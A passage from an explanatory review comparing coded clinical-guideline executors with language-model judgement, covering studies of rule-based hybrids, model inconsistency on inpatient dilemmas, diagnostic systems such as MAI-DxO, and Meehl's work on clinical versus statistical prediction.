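| + chain of thought (reasoning in writing before answering) | 58.3% | 52.1% |
| + nine worked examples | 35.4% | 11.0% |
| + five attempts, keeping the most common answer | 36.1% | 12.5% |
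| + output limited to valid answers, no chain of thought | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| Rule executor | 79.9% | 86.8% |

Giving the model the rules helped a great deal, but none of the later techniques raised its overall agreement. Worked examples lowered agreement sharply, even though the researchers had labelled them with the rule executor's decisions. The best prompt was still 20.4 points behind the code.

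The gap between the executor and the model with chain of thought disappears on a less demanding measure, which counts an answer as correct if it falls in the right broad group of scenarios. Both scored 94.2%. The model's additional errors on exact agreement seem to have come from putting patients in the right group but picking the wrong scenario within it. The gap in exact agreement was widest for patients with metastatic cancer, whose scenarios differ in details such as whether an earlier treatment has failed.

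The executor follows its rules every time, so its 79.9% score measures how often its output matched the reference answers. A keyword program produced those answers by inferring each scenario from the clinician's plan. Clinicians sometimes depart from guidelines, the program may have misread some plans, and the patient states may have contained errors, any of which would lower the score. The comparison between model and code is still informative because both were scored against the same reference answers.

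A more serious limit is that the models tested had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. Leading models are far larger. Applying nine conditions in a fixed order should not be hard for a leading model, so it would probably trail the executor by much less. Lu and colleagues didn't test whether the leading models that drafted the rule code could replace the executor.

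The result therefore applies most directly to hospitals that run a small model on their own computers. For the strongest models, the case for code depends less on accuracy and more on the fact that code gives the same answer every time and a reviewer can inspect each step.

On two other benchmarks, the advantage of MedDEx ranged from negligible to large. MedGUIDE consists of 7,747 multiple-choice questions built on guideline decision trees. With the model Qwen3-8B, MedDEx answered 69.7% correctly, against 69.4% for MedAgents. According to the MedDEx paper, the gap was small because several options often remained after the rules had run, so the model still had to choose.

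MedDEx needed 2 model calls and 1.1 seconds per case, while MedAgents needed about 21 calls and 152 seconds. But a single call to the same model took 0.9 seconds and scored 68.8%. A hospital would gain almost no speed or accuracy by adding rules for questions like these.

On MEGA-CDP, MedDEx reached 96.3% agreement with the reference conclusions, and the best system in which a model followed the guideline reached 83.7%. This test favours the rules because the researchers compiled them from the benchmark's own decision trees, which were also the source of the patient cases. Errors in translating a guideline into code, which are common in practice, therefore could not lower MedDEx's score. The percentages are not comparable with those of Chen and colleagues because the scoring is different. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 60.9% in their test and 83.2% in this one.

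### When the rules receive the wrong facts

The strongest evidence against relying on the executor alone comes from the same paper. Lu and colleagues kept the rules the same but made the inputs progressively worse. When MedDEx had to work out the cancer stage itself, the full system chose the same scenario as the clinician in 67.0% of cases.

- Without the code that calculates the stage, agreement was 65.3%.
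- Without the separate model call that gathers evidence for staging as well, it was 54.5%.
- With a free-text summary in place of the structured patient state, and the model's own guess at the stage, it was 24.7%.

A small model with good inputs and the written rules had reached 59.5%, so the quality of the inputs can matter more than whether a model or code follows the guideline. LCAgent's results also suggest this. LCAgent selects the scenario by rule but works from a patient profile that the model writes. With Llama-3.1-8B on the English records, its treatment plans scored 35.9 out of 100 for agreement with the clinicians' plans. MedDEx scored 63.3, and several systems that used no rules also scored higher than LCAgent. With Qwen3-8B on the Chinese records, however, LCAgent scored higher than MedDEx, 65.6 to 60.9.

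Another experiment varied the form of the patient state and the method of staging separately. Replacing free text with a structured state raised the agreement score for the final plan by about 9 points, and having code calculate the stage added about 2 points. The executor also helps by narrowing what the model reads before it writes. Agreement fell by 15.7 points when the model received guideline text for all nine scenarios instead of just the selected one, but by only 4.7 points when a model, rather than the rules, selected the scenario.

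With Qwen2.5-7B on the English records, MedDEx got the complete stage right for only 26.9% of patients, compared with 8.1% for the model alone. The staging calculation is fixed, so most of the errors probably arose when the model extracted evidence from the record. Many of these errors did not affect the treatment scenario, so MedDEx got the scenario right much more often than the stage.

Running the guideline as code can fix errors in applying it, but not errors in reading the patient's facts. Suppose a model reads the decisive facts correctly for 90 out of 100 patients, then follows the guideline correctly for 95% of those 90. About 86 patients get the right recommendation. Replacing the second step with faultless code raises the number to 90, but helping the other ten requires someone to improve or check the reading. As models get better at following written rules, the benefit of using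 code will shrink to fewer than four patients in 100, while the ten reading errors will remain unless reading improves too.

### Calculators and decision rules as tools

In other systems, the model chooses which coded tool to run, such as a heart attack risk calculator, then supplies the inputs and explains the result. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, a narrative review, describes an experiment in which Goodell and colleagues gave models purpose-built tools for clinical calculations. The tools cut the share of wrong answers from 88% to 16% for a Llama-based system and from 64% to 4.8% for a GPT-based one. The review concludes that validated tools should do the computing, while models choose the tool and explain its output.

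In *AgentMD*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied this idea on a large scale. GPT-3.5 searched the abstracts of about 340,000 medical articles for risk scores, and GPT-4 wrote the scores as code and checked them, producing 2,164 calculators. In a sample of 100, people judged the computing logic correct in about 88%. The calculators' results differed from hand calculations in 8.4% of 500 trials. A calculator can therefore return a wrong number, particularly when a model wrote it from an abstract.

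The team then wrote 350 multiple-choice questions that each required a calculator but did not name it. GPT-4 answered 40.9% correctly by reasoning step by step and 87.7% with the calculators. Even GPT-3.5, a much weaker model, reached 54.6% with them. In an easier version, the researchers gave the model the right calculator, either as code or as the text of the abstract. The model answered better with the code, which agrees with what Lu and colleagues found for guidelines.

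Most of the remaining errors, 36 of about 43, came from choosing the wrong calculator. GPT-4 picked an unsuitable calculator for 62 questions but still answered 26 of them correctly, perhaps because similar calculators often give similar results. When it chose the right calculator, it answered about 98% of the questions correctly. The questions were somewhat artificial because GPT-4 wrote them from calculators that had already passed a manual check.

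Real notes are harder to match to the right rules than synthetic ones. In *CDR-Agent*, Xiang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) built a system for emergency departments and coded its 15 decision rules for injured patients by hand. The system finds relevant rules by comparing the note with descriptions of the rules. GPT-4o then extracts the facts, and code runs the rules. On 400 synthetic notes, the system selected exactly the right rules 98.3% of the time, against 42.0% for GPT-4o alone. On 144 notes from public datasets, including hospital records, the system did so 51.3% of the time, against 42.6% for GPT-4o alone.

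The real notes also exposed a problem with missing facts. One of the 15 rules, the NEXUS criteria, helps doctors decide whether an injured patient needs a scan of the neck. It lists five findings:

- tenderness along the middle of the neck
- a neurological deficit, such as weakness or numbness
- reduced alertness
- intoxication
- another injury painful enough to distract the patient

If none of the five findings is present, the patient does not need a scan. The code treats any finding that the note doesn't mention as absent, so a note that mentions none of them leads to "Imaging not necessary", even if nobody examined the patient's neck.

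Xiang and colleagues chose this default for automated testing, to stop the model from inventing values, and they write that clinicians could supply the missing facts in practice. The default probably affected the results. On the real notes, the system recommended imaging for 68.3% of the patients who had received it, compared with 93.6% for GPT-4o alone. The system avoided recommending imaging for 98.3% of the patients who had not received it, compared with 65.2% for GPT-4o. The researchers attribute the system's cautious recommendations to insufficient information in the notes. GPT-4o inferred from each note whether the patient had been scanned, and some of those scans may have been unnecessary, so the figures do not show how many injuries either system would have missed.

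AgentMD handles missing facts more safely. It runs the calculator with the best and worst possible values and reports the range, so a clinician can see whether the missing fact matters.

Tools help less when the task involves more than the calculation. *RiskAgent* (2025) describes a system that calls validated risk calculators. The system, using GPT-4o, was tested on MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculation questions it was not designed for. It did better than GPT-4o without the tools, but still answered only 67.7% of the questions correctly.

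A small study from Malaysia on dosing the antibiotic vancomycin scored the calculation and the model's work separately. Too low a dose fails to control the infection and too high a dose can damage the kidneys, so pharmacists measure the drug's level in the blood, calculate how quickly the patient clears it and adjust the dose. The researchers built a system, TDM-AID, that does the calculation in code and has GPT-4o interpret the result. They tested it on 30 past cases from Hospital Tengku Ampuan Rahimah, and two expert pharmacists scored the output against the original consultations, according to a summary by Apolitical, a platform for public servants.

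| Part of the task | Result |
|---|---|
| Calculation in code | 100% accuracy |
| Clinical judgement and main recommendation | 83% (median score) |
| Predicting the effect of the new dose | 58% |
| When to take the next blood sample | 0%; failed in every case |

In 17% of the cases, or about five patients, the system recommended a dose above a safety limit the researchers had set in advance. Accurate calculation did not prevent this because no code checked the recommended doses against the limit. The sample is small. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and a newer model might do considerably better on the parts that went wrong. The timing failure also looks fixable with a required field or another rule.

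### One misread weight

In such a system, a reading error by the model can lead the rules to the wrong dose. The 82-year-old patient on apixaban qualifies for the lower dose by meeting two of the label's three criteria, age and weight (the cut-off is 60 kg). Suppose the admission note gives the patient's weight as 58 kg, down from 68 kg in the spring, and the model records the older figure. The rules would then count only the age criterion and recommend the higher dose if the doctor decides to resume the drug after the bleed.

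| Step | Carried out by | Weight read correctly | Weight misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the note | Model | Age 82, weight 58 kg, creatinine 1.3 | Age 82, weight 68 kg, creatinine 1.3 |
| Count the criteria | Code | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 |
| Choose the dose | Code | 2.5 mg twice daily | 5 mg twice daily |
| Write the plan | Model | Reduced dose, citing age and weight | Full dose, because only age counts |

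The misread weight doubles the dose for a patient who has recently bled. The code raises no error, because it applied the label correctly to the facts it received. The written plan would also look sound to anyone who did not know the patient's weight. A model that did every step itself could make the same reading error, and might also miscount the criteria.

Other misreadings would do no harm here. If the model recorded the weight as 55 kg, or the creatinine as 1.8, the patient would still meet at least two criteria and the dose would stay at 2.5 mg. A test that reports only the percentage of facts a model extracts correctly would count all these errors equally. Testers can find the dangerous ones only by running the rules on both the extracted and the correct facts and comparing the recommendations.

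Missing facts need the same treatment. If the note gave no weight and the code counted the criterion as unmet, as CDR-Agent's default would, the patient would get the full 5 mg dose. Running the rule with both possible answers, as AgentMD does, would return 2.5 mg for a low weight and 5 mg for a higher one, so the system could ask for the weight. If only the creatinine were missing, both answers would give 2.5 mg and nobody would need to wait for the result.

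Code can catch some of the model's reading errors before it calculates a dose. *System Architecture and Operational Principles for a Configurable Clinical Decision Support System* describes dosing software that first checks the dosing history, sampling times and measured drug levels for inconsistencies. If a note gave the patient's weight as 128 lb (58 kg) and the model recorded 128 kg, a similar check could compare that figure with earlier weights and flag the difference.

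However, it would probably accept 68 kg, because the patient weighed that much a few months earlier. To catch this error, the system would have to store a date with each weight and use the latest. MedDEx provides another chance to catch it, because the model receives the whole record again when it writes the plan and might detect that the weights differ. Lu and colleagues did not measure how often it would.

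Gupta and colleagues want a clinician to check that the system has represented the patient's facts correctly. This check is practical for apixaban because the dose depends on three values. The screen can show each value beside the sentence it came from, so a doctor who sees "68 kg" next to "58 kg, down from 68 kg in the spring" can correct the weight before the code runs.

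## How models reason about cases the guideline does not settle

Once a doctor corrects the 82-year-old patient's weight, code returns the right dose of apixaban. Correcting the record doesn't settle when to restart the drug after the bleed, because the label gives no interval. Any advice the software gives on that question has to rely on model judgement.

### Why guidelines leave cases open

Guidelines leave cases open for several reasons, and the reason affects what a useful answer would contain.

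| Why the guideline does not settle the case | Example | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| It makes no recommendation | Whether to send home a patient who has recovered from pneumonia but whose creatinine has risen slightly | A statement that the guideline is silent, the risks on each side, and what to check after either choice |
| The evidence is weak | When to restart an anticoagulant after a bleeding ulcer | The range of defensible dates and the kind of studies behind it |
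| A measurement is borderline | A haemoglobin of 6.9 g/dL when the threshold for transfusion is 7 | How much the result might vary on a repeat test, and what else about the patient matters |
| The patient is unlike those in the trials | Pausing an anticoagulant in someone with a higher stroke risk than the trial's participants | The difference, and which option it probably favours |
| The choice depends on the patient's preferences | A patient who fears a stroke more than another bleed | The likely results of each option, and a question for the patient |

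The 82-year-old could fit several rows, including the last, since nobody has recorded which outcome the patient fears more.

The way to resolve a case depends on why the guideline does not settle it. A second blood test may clarify a borderline result within hours, and better trials could eventually support a recommendation where none exists. When the choice depends on the patient's preferences, only the patient can supply the missing information, and a model that answers without it has assumed a preference.

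Borderline measurements are unusual because a coded rule can handle them easily. Under a guideline to transfuse below 7 g/dL, the rule executor will recommend a transfusion at 6.9. The case is grey only if the guideline allows exceptions, such as for a patient whose heart may not cope with the extra fluid.

Guidelines can also contradict each other. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* describes 30 fictitious patients for whom American imaging recommendations differ from those of another country. A hospital can settle most such cases in advance by deciding whose guidance it follows, and a good answer then names the guideline the model applied.

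Greenhalgh observed that some answers to a clinical question are certainly wrong even when no single answer is right. A tester can still mark a model down for misstating a fact, proposing something dangerous or leaving out the consideration that the decision depends on.

### Four dilemmas from a hospital ward

Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, wrote four short cases about which clinicians are known to differ. Each ended in a yes-or-no question:

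1. A 58-year-old in hospital with worsening heart failure also has coronary and kidney disease. The patient's haemoglobin has been between 7 and 7.5 g/dL throughout the stay and is 6.9 on day six. Should the doctors transfuse today?
2. A 72-year-old takes apixaban for atrial fibrillation and once had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief loss of blood supply to part of the brain. The patient came in with a bleeding ulcer, which doctors cauterised. On day two there is no sign of bleeding and the patient is eager to go home. Should apixaban restart before discharge?
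3. A 67-year-old with chronic kidney disease feels much better after four days of antibiotics for pneumonia, but creatinine has risen from 1.6 to 1.85 mg/dL since yesterday. This patient is also eager to go home. Should the doctors agree?
4. A 67-year-old on apixaban, with a past stroke and diseased arteries in the heart and legs, needs an angiogram. The vascular team wants to pause the drug beforehand. Should the doctors "bridge", meaning give a short-acting anticoagulant to cover part of the gap?

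The researchers put each case to six systems in March and April 2025, using the public web versions with default settings. Five were general-purpose models, and the sixth, OpenEvidence, specialises in biomedical literature. In the prompt, the researchers told the model it was an expert hospitalist (a doctor who treats inpatients) and asked what it would do and why. Each system answered each case five times, in a fresh session each time, giving 120 answers. The table gives each system's most common answer and how many of the five runs produced it.

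| System | Transfuse? | Restart apixaban? | Discharge? | Bridge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No (4) | Yes (4) | Yes (5) | No (5) |
| GPT-o1 | Yes (5) | No (3) | No (5) | No (5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No (3) | No (5) | No (4) | No (5) |
| Grok 3 | Yes (3) | No (3) | Yes (4) | Yes (3) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes (4) | Yes (4) | No (5) | No (3) |
| OpenEvidence | Yes (5) | Yes (5) | Yes (5) | No (5) |

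The systems disagreed on every case, and no two gave the same set of four recommendations. Of the 30 answers from individual runs for each case, 20 favoured transfusion, 17 restarting apixaban, 15 discharge and 5 bridging.

Individual models also contradicted themselves, recommending the opposite of their usual choice for a case in 18 of the 120 answers. Each model answered the same yes-or-no question five times per case, so at least three of the five answers (60%) had to match. Coin tosses would match 69% of the time on average. Grok 3 averaged 65% across the four cases, so its choices were about as repeatable as coin tosses, although 20 answers are too few to measure this precisely.

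The apixaban case resembles that of the 82-year-old. Systems that favoured restarting emphasised that the doctors had stopped the bleeding, while those that favoured waiting emphasised that the ulcer still had to heal. Suggested waits ranged from 4 to 14 days. Five of the six systems mentioned the patient's stroke risk, so most had the main facts but weighed them differently.

Some of the reasoning was wrong. In the discharge case, Gemini consistently misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The diagnosis usually requires creatinine to rise by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or by at least 50% within a week, and this patient's had risen by 0.25 mg/dL. Ordinary code could have checked those criteria and left only the discharge decision to the model.

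Repeatable answers were not always the most thorough. OpenEvidence gave the same recommendation every time, in short, authoritative terms, but in the apixaban case it was the only system that left out both stroke risk and a drug to protect the stomach. In the bridging case, Grok 3, the least consistent system, was the only one to mention that the patient's stroke risk was higher than that of the people in BRIDGE, the trial behind the usual advice.

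Patient preferences received little attention. Both the apixaban patient and the pneumonia patient were eager to go home, but Landon and colleagues list patient preference among the key considerations only for GPT-4o and Grok 3, and only in the discharge case. They also report that none of the systems' responses explicitly stated that the cases were uncertain.

The study's design probably made the models look less consistent than they would be in practice. The cases were only a few sentences long, and the researchers allowed no follow-up questions. They also counted "I would lean toward" and "I would definitely" as the same recommendation, so a model that moved from slightly favoring one option to slightly favoring another could be recorded as reversing itself. The models tested are much less capable than those of late 2026, which may answer the same case more consistently.

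Models can give more consistent answers when guidelines cover the decision. *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models* tested models on one such decision, how to treat a diseased heart valve. GPT-4 and PaLM 2, both from 2023, recommended the same treatment for the same patient across ten runs, while smaller models contradicted themselves. The comparison is rough because the models and cases differ, but it suggests that some of the inconsistency comes from the dilemma itself. A model that recommends the same treatment each time could still be unreliable, as every model in the study also made false or inconsistent statements.

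### Choosing a first diabetes drug

The ward study did not compare the models with clinicians. In *Large Language Model GPT-4 Compared to Endocrinologist Responses on Initial Choice*, Flory, Ancker and colleagues (2025) presented GPT-4 and 31 endocrinologists with hypothetical diabetes patients and asked them to choose between metformin, a long-established drug, and another treatment.

| Who chose | Share of choices that were metformin |
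|---|---|
| Endocrinologists | 31% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 12% |
| GPT-4, prompt encouraging metformin | 25% |

Impaired kidney function and a history of stomach or bowel trouble are reasons for caution with metformin. For patients with either, GPT-4 chose metformin in 2.9% of cases and the endocrinologists chose it in 21%, about seven times as often. Across all patients, the endocrinologists chose it about 2.6 times as often as GPT-4 with the basic prompt.

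These rates don't show that GPT-4 chose badly. Suppose 31% of specialists would give metformin to each of ten similar patients. A model that always followed the majority would give it to none of them, a rate of 0%. But if doctors relied on such a model, an option that many specialists consider reasonable would almost disappear from practice.

The effect of the prompt is more worrying, because encouraging metformin in the instructions doubled how often GPT-4 chose it. Whoever writes those instructions therefore influences the treatment of every patient the system is used for, much as a guideline committee does, but without publishing their reasoning as a committee does. A hospital should review and version a prompt like this as carefully as its coded rules.

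GPT-4's choices were stable across repeated trials except when kidney function was intermediate. This is the borderline case from the table above, and Xie and Du found that guidelines set different kidney-function limits for the drug involved. Flory and colleagues tested a model that is now several generations old, so the percentages probably differ for current models. The influence of the prompt is worth testing in any model.

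### Finding what no rule looks for

The best argument for model judgement comes from diagnosis, where a model can connect any details in the record, not only the facts that a rule's author listed.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is the most prominent example. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version and the test built for it, which turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The system starts with two or three sentences about the patient. At each turn it can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

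A second model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and gives a finding only when the system requests it. If the system orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the gatekeeper generates a plausible result, since replying "not available" would hint that the system was on the wrong track. Doctors who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies flagged eight as possible problems and agreed that none gave away the diagnosis. A third model then scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counts as correct.

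MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors:

- one keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates it after each finding
- one picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them
- one argues against the leading diagnosis and looks for evidence that contradicts it
- one objects to expensive tests that would add little
- one checks the others' work for consistency and valid test names

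The current results come from Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), an announcement accompanying a paper in *Science* on 22 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO named the expected diagnosis in 83% of the journal cases. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

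One of the paper's cases, described by the Chinese news site ifeng in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), illustrates the advantage. The patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve problems, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO connected the gum and tooth problems with an earlier gastric bypass and a diet almost without fruit, proposed scurvy as a possible diagnosis and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed it. A hospital could write a rule for scurvy after gastric bypass, but someone would have to anticipate that combination and thousands of other rare ones.

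Models have also done well with real records. Researchers from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, on patients from the hospital's emergency department. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes one of these cases, a patient with lupus, in which the model's answer proved correct.

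These studies show that models can find diagnoses that many doctors miss. The Microsoft study's comparison is still somewhat unfair to hospital medicine, because each physician worked alone, without specialist colleagues. The simulation also did not measure treatment or patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess.

More importantly for grey-zone cases, each journal case has a correct answer, such as scurvy, which the gatekeeper has from the start. In the apixaban dilemma, by contrast, the doctors know the diagnosis and still have to choose between two risks. A high score on the journal cases is good evidence that a model can gather and connect facts, but only indirect evidence that it weighs such risks well.

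### Early guesses, prompt formats and expensive tests

The main evidence against relying on model judgement concerns the stage when several diagnoses are still possible. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models ranged from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models worked through each case in steps: possible diagnoses (the differential diagnosis), tests, final diagnosis and management.

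The models often failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions and did best on the final diagnosis. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open.

The 80% figure is easy to misread because the questions asked for every correct option, and an answer failed if it missed one or added a wrong one. Overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%, so many of the failed answers were probably close to complete. A model could also fail by listing one disease too many, which is the opposite of settling on a diagnosis too early. No clinicians took the test, and the researchers left optional reasoning settings and web search off.

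The study's headline score needs similar care. The researchers plotted each model's accuracy in five areas on the axes of a radar chart and divided the area of the resulting shape by the largest area possible. If *a*₁ to *a*₅ are the accuracies in order around the chart, this works out as:

- score = (*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁) / 5

The best model, Grok 4, scored 0.78. A model with 88% accuracy in every area would score about 0.77, because the formula multiplies accuracies together. Drawing the same five results in a different order can also change the score.

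The pattern across the steps is more convincing than either number. According to 凤凰网, Microsoft's researchers similarly found that GPT-5 and o3, working alone, sometimes followed a mistaken first impression and failed to change direction. The panel's doctor who argues against the leading diagnosis is meant to prevent this. In the 2025 version, the panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies, so better instructions can correct at least part of the weakness.

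Models also react to medically irrelevant features of the prompt. Modi, Krull and Johnson (2026) made 355 systematic changes to physician-validated cancer cases and tested GPT-5 and two open medical models. Changing only the format of the prompt shifted the accuracy of cancer staging by over 50%. Staging follows published criteria, so legitimate differences of opinion cannot explain a shift of that size. A rule executor can also calculate the stage, as one does in MedDEx.

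The same study found that models gave a definite stage even when the case didn't contain enough information to determine one. This fault matters more in grey-zone cases, where the best answer may be that the record does not settle the question. Another experiment suggests a possible reason for it. When researchers replaced the correct option in medical exam questions with "none of the above", every model's accuracy fell, in one example from 80% to 42%, according to PcMED Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?*. Exam questions differ from patient cases, but a model that struggles to reject every listed option may also struggle to report that a guideline gives no answer.

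*The Medium is the Message* tests whether treatment recommendations change with differences that could easily occur in real patients' messages. The researchers inserted extra spaces, made the language more hesitant or more colourful, and changed or removed the patient's gender. When the medical facts are the same, a hesitant patient should get the same advice as a confident one. A coded rule will give both the same advice if its inputs are correct, but a model that extracts those inputs from the note could still be affected by the wording.

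Finally, model judgement can be expensive. Xi (2026), in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, summarises a study of 200 cases in which the tests and referrals models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended. An extra test is sometimes worth its cost because it finds a serious disease. But unnecessary tests cause false alarms and delay, and ordering another test is an easy way to postpone a difficult decision.

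The 2025 results for MAI-DxO suggest that instructions can limit this spending too:

| Who diagnosed the journal cases | Correct | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, without references | 20% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limiting costs | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, for maximum accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

On its own, o3 spent about 2.6 times as much as the physicians, close to the ratio in the 200-case study. With a panel that included a doctor responsible for costs, it spent less than the physicians and was slightly more accurate than it was alone. Hospitals should therefore measure the cost of the configured system they intend to use, because the cost of the model alone may be a poor guide.

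### Is variation a fault when clinicians disagree?

Doctors often disagree about cases the guideline does not settle, and even about more routine ones, so it would be unreasonable to expect models to agree on them. *Evaluating the Performance and Safety of Large Language Models*, which covers treatment plans for 50 patients with type 2 diabetes, reports only moderate agreement among physicians, between 0.51 and 0.67 depending on the aspect of the plan, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

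In a commentary for Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Landon and colleagues write that they were not surprised that answers differed between models, but were surprised by how often a single model gave conflicting answers.

Disagreement between doctors and variation between a model's runs have different consequences. When two doctors disagree, each can explain their reasons, and everyone can see that the decision is open. A doctor who asks a model once sees no such disagreement. If a model recommends restarting apixaban in three runs out of five, two doctors who each ask once about the same patient have a 48% chance (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) of getting opposite advice without knowing it.

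Even if restarting and waiting are equally good on average, a model that picks between them at random can harm individual patients. A patient who dreads a stroke has a good reason to restart early, and will lose out if the model happens to recommend waiting and nobody mentions the alternative. Clinical trials also assign treatments at random when the options seem equally good, but participants know that chance will decide and have agreed to it, and the researchers record the results so that later patients benefit. None of this happens when a model's random choice is presented as expert advice.

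Developers can make a model's answers more repeatable by lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters its choice of words. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, for example, describes an audit of 60 ethical dilemmas with the temperature at zero. This would not solve the problem, because it hides how close the decision was. A model whose answers would have split three to two might now recommend restarting every time, with no better reason than before.

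Variation is therefore a fault when models differ on facts, definitions or the options a guideline rules out. When they differ between defensible options, the problem is that the clinician sees only one of them. Landon and colleagues suggest asking again or asking several models, which would reveal the variation. Busy doctors may not do this, and those who do could keep the answer they prefer. It would be safer for the software to present the options itself.

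### Several options or one firm answer

For the 82-year-old, a model might produce a single confident line:

> Restart apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily on day 7 after the bleed.

The dose comes from the label, but the date is one of many the model could have given, and the sentence presents both with equal certainty. A better answer would separate them:

If the patient restarts the anticoagulant, the label dose is 2.5 mg twice daily because of their age and weight. The label gives no restart date, and the options run from restarting at discharge to waiting about two weeks. Restarting earlier is favoured if stroke risk is high and doctors found and treated the source of the bleed, while waiting longer is favoured if the source was not found or is likely to bleed again. The record doesn't include the endoscopy result or whether the patient fears a stroke or a bleed more. The model has a weak preference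 for restarting at about one week.

The range of dates in this invented example comes from the answers in the ward study, and a hospital would replace it with one its own specialists accept. The longer answer takes more time to read, but it names the two facts the doctor should find out. It also keeps a recommendation, marked as a weak preference, for doctors who want one.

Listing options has risks too. A model that hedges about everything is unhelpful, and one that treats a settled question as open could be dangerous. For instance, the label contraindicates apixaban while the patient is still bleeding, so "restart today" should not be listed as an option. The rule executor can remove such options before the clinician sees them.

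MedDEx already has most of what this requires. When its code returns several permitted recommendations, the software could show the clinician all of them, with the model's choice marked, instead of only the one in the plan. Where the guideline does not specify the permitted options, as with the restart date, the model would have to draft the list and specialists check it.

This also suggests a better way to test models on grey-zone cases. Testers could run each case several times, as Landon and colleagues did, but compare the lists of options, the reasons and the missing facts as well as the final choice. If the list stays the same while a weak preference moves between day 5 and day 7, the doctor loses little. If an option or a risk appears in one run but not the next, the doctor's decision may depend on which run they saw.

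## When a departure from an applicable guideline is justified

The apixaban label gives no restart date, so a model that proposes one does not contradict a rule. The case is harder when a rule applies, the record holds every fact it needs, and the model still recommends something else because the notes suggest that this patient is an exception. An override is a decision by a model or clinician to depart from what a rule or alert recommends. Psychologists compared expert judgement with fixed formulas long before language models existed, and most of their evidence favours the formulas.

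### Meehl's comparison of clinicians and formulas

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether an expert who weighs information informally predicts better than a formula that always combines it in the same way. According to *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025), the comparison applies to questions with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole, and the expert and the formula must have the same data. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

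The earliest study Meehl found used a formula much like the apixaban dosing rule. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners 0 or 1 on each of 21 factors, such as whether they had held a job, and added up the points. With a cut-off of ten points, the formula was correct for 86% of the men it expected to succeed on parole and 51% of those it expected to fail. One prison psychiatrist scored 85% and 30%, and another scored 80% and 51%. The formula barely beat or matched the better psychiatrist on each measure, but it classified every man, while the psychiatrists could label a man "uncertain".

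Later studies mostly support the same conclusion. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction, meaning any fixed procedure, was about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and many of the others were close to ties. Meehl wrote in his 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that no more than 5% of studies favoured the clinician. A 2006 review of 48 predictions, which Recht also describes, was slightly more favourable to clinicians, with 52% favouring statistical methods, 38% showing similar performance and 10% favouring clinical judgement.

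None of these studies tested a language model, and few guidelines are statistical formulas like those Meehl described. Recht separates rules based on counts of past outcomes from rules that are merely fixed, such as the income threshold for a tax credit. Many guideline cut-offs are a mixture of the two, because a committee chose them after reading the trials. Meehl's evidence therefore supports guidelines less strongly than it supports statistical formulas. It is still a good reason to be suspicious of a departure from a guideline when the model uses the same facts as the rule and only weighs them differently.

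### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the best-known example of a justified exception. Suppose a statistical table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will lower the estimate to almost zero, even though the table doesn't account for broken legs.

The example is encouraging for hybrid systems because a model might find the broken leg in a note. But a broken leg is an unusually good reason to depart from a rule, since anyone can verify it and it nearly settles the question by itself. Most rules also omit whether a patient seems frail, but two doctors might disagree about that, and frailty alone doesn't determine how much the treatment should change.

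Meehl expected experts to prove that their exceptions were sound. He wrote that however a clinician arrives at a guess, "we can check up on him actuarially", meaning we can count how often such guesses turn out to be right.

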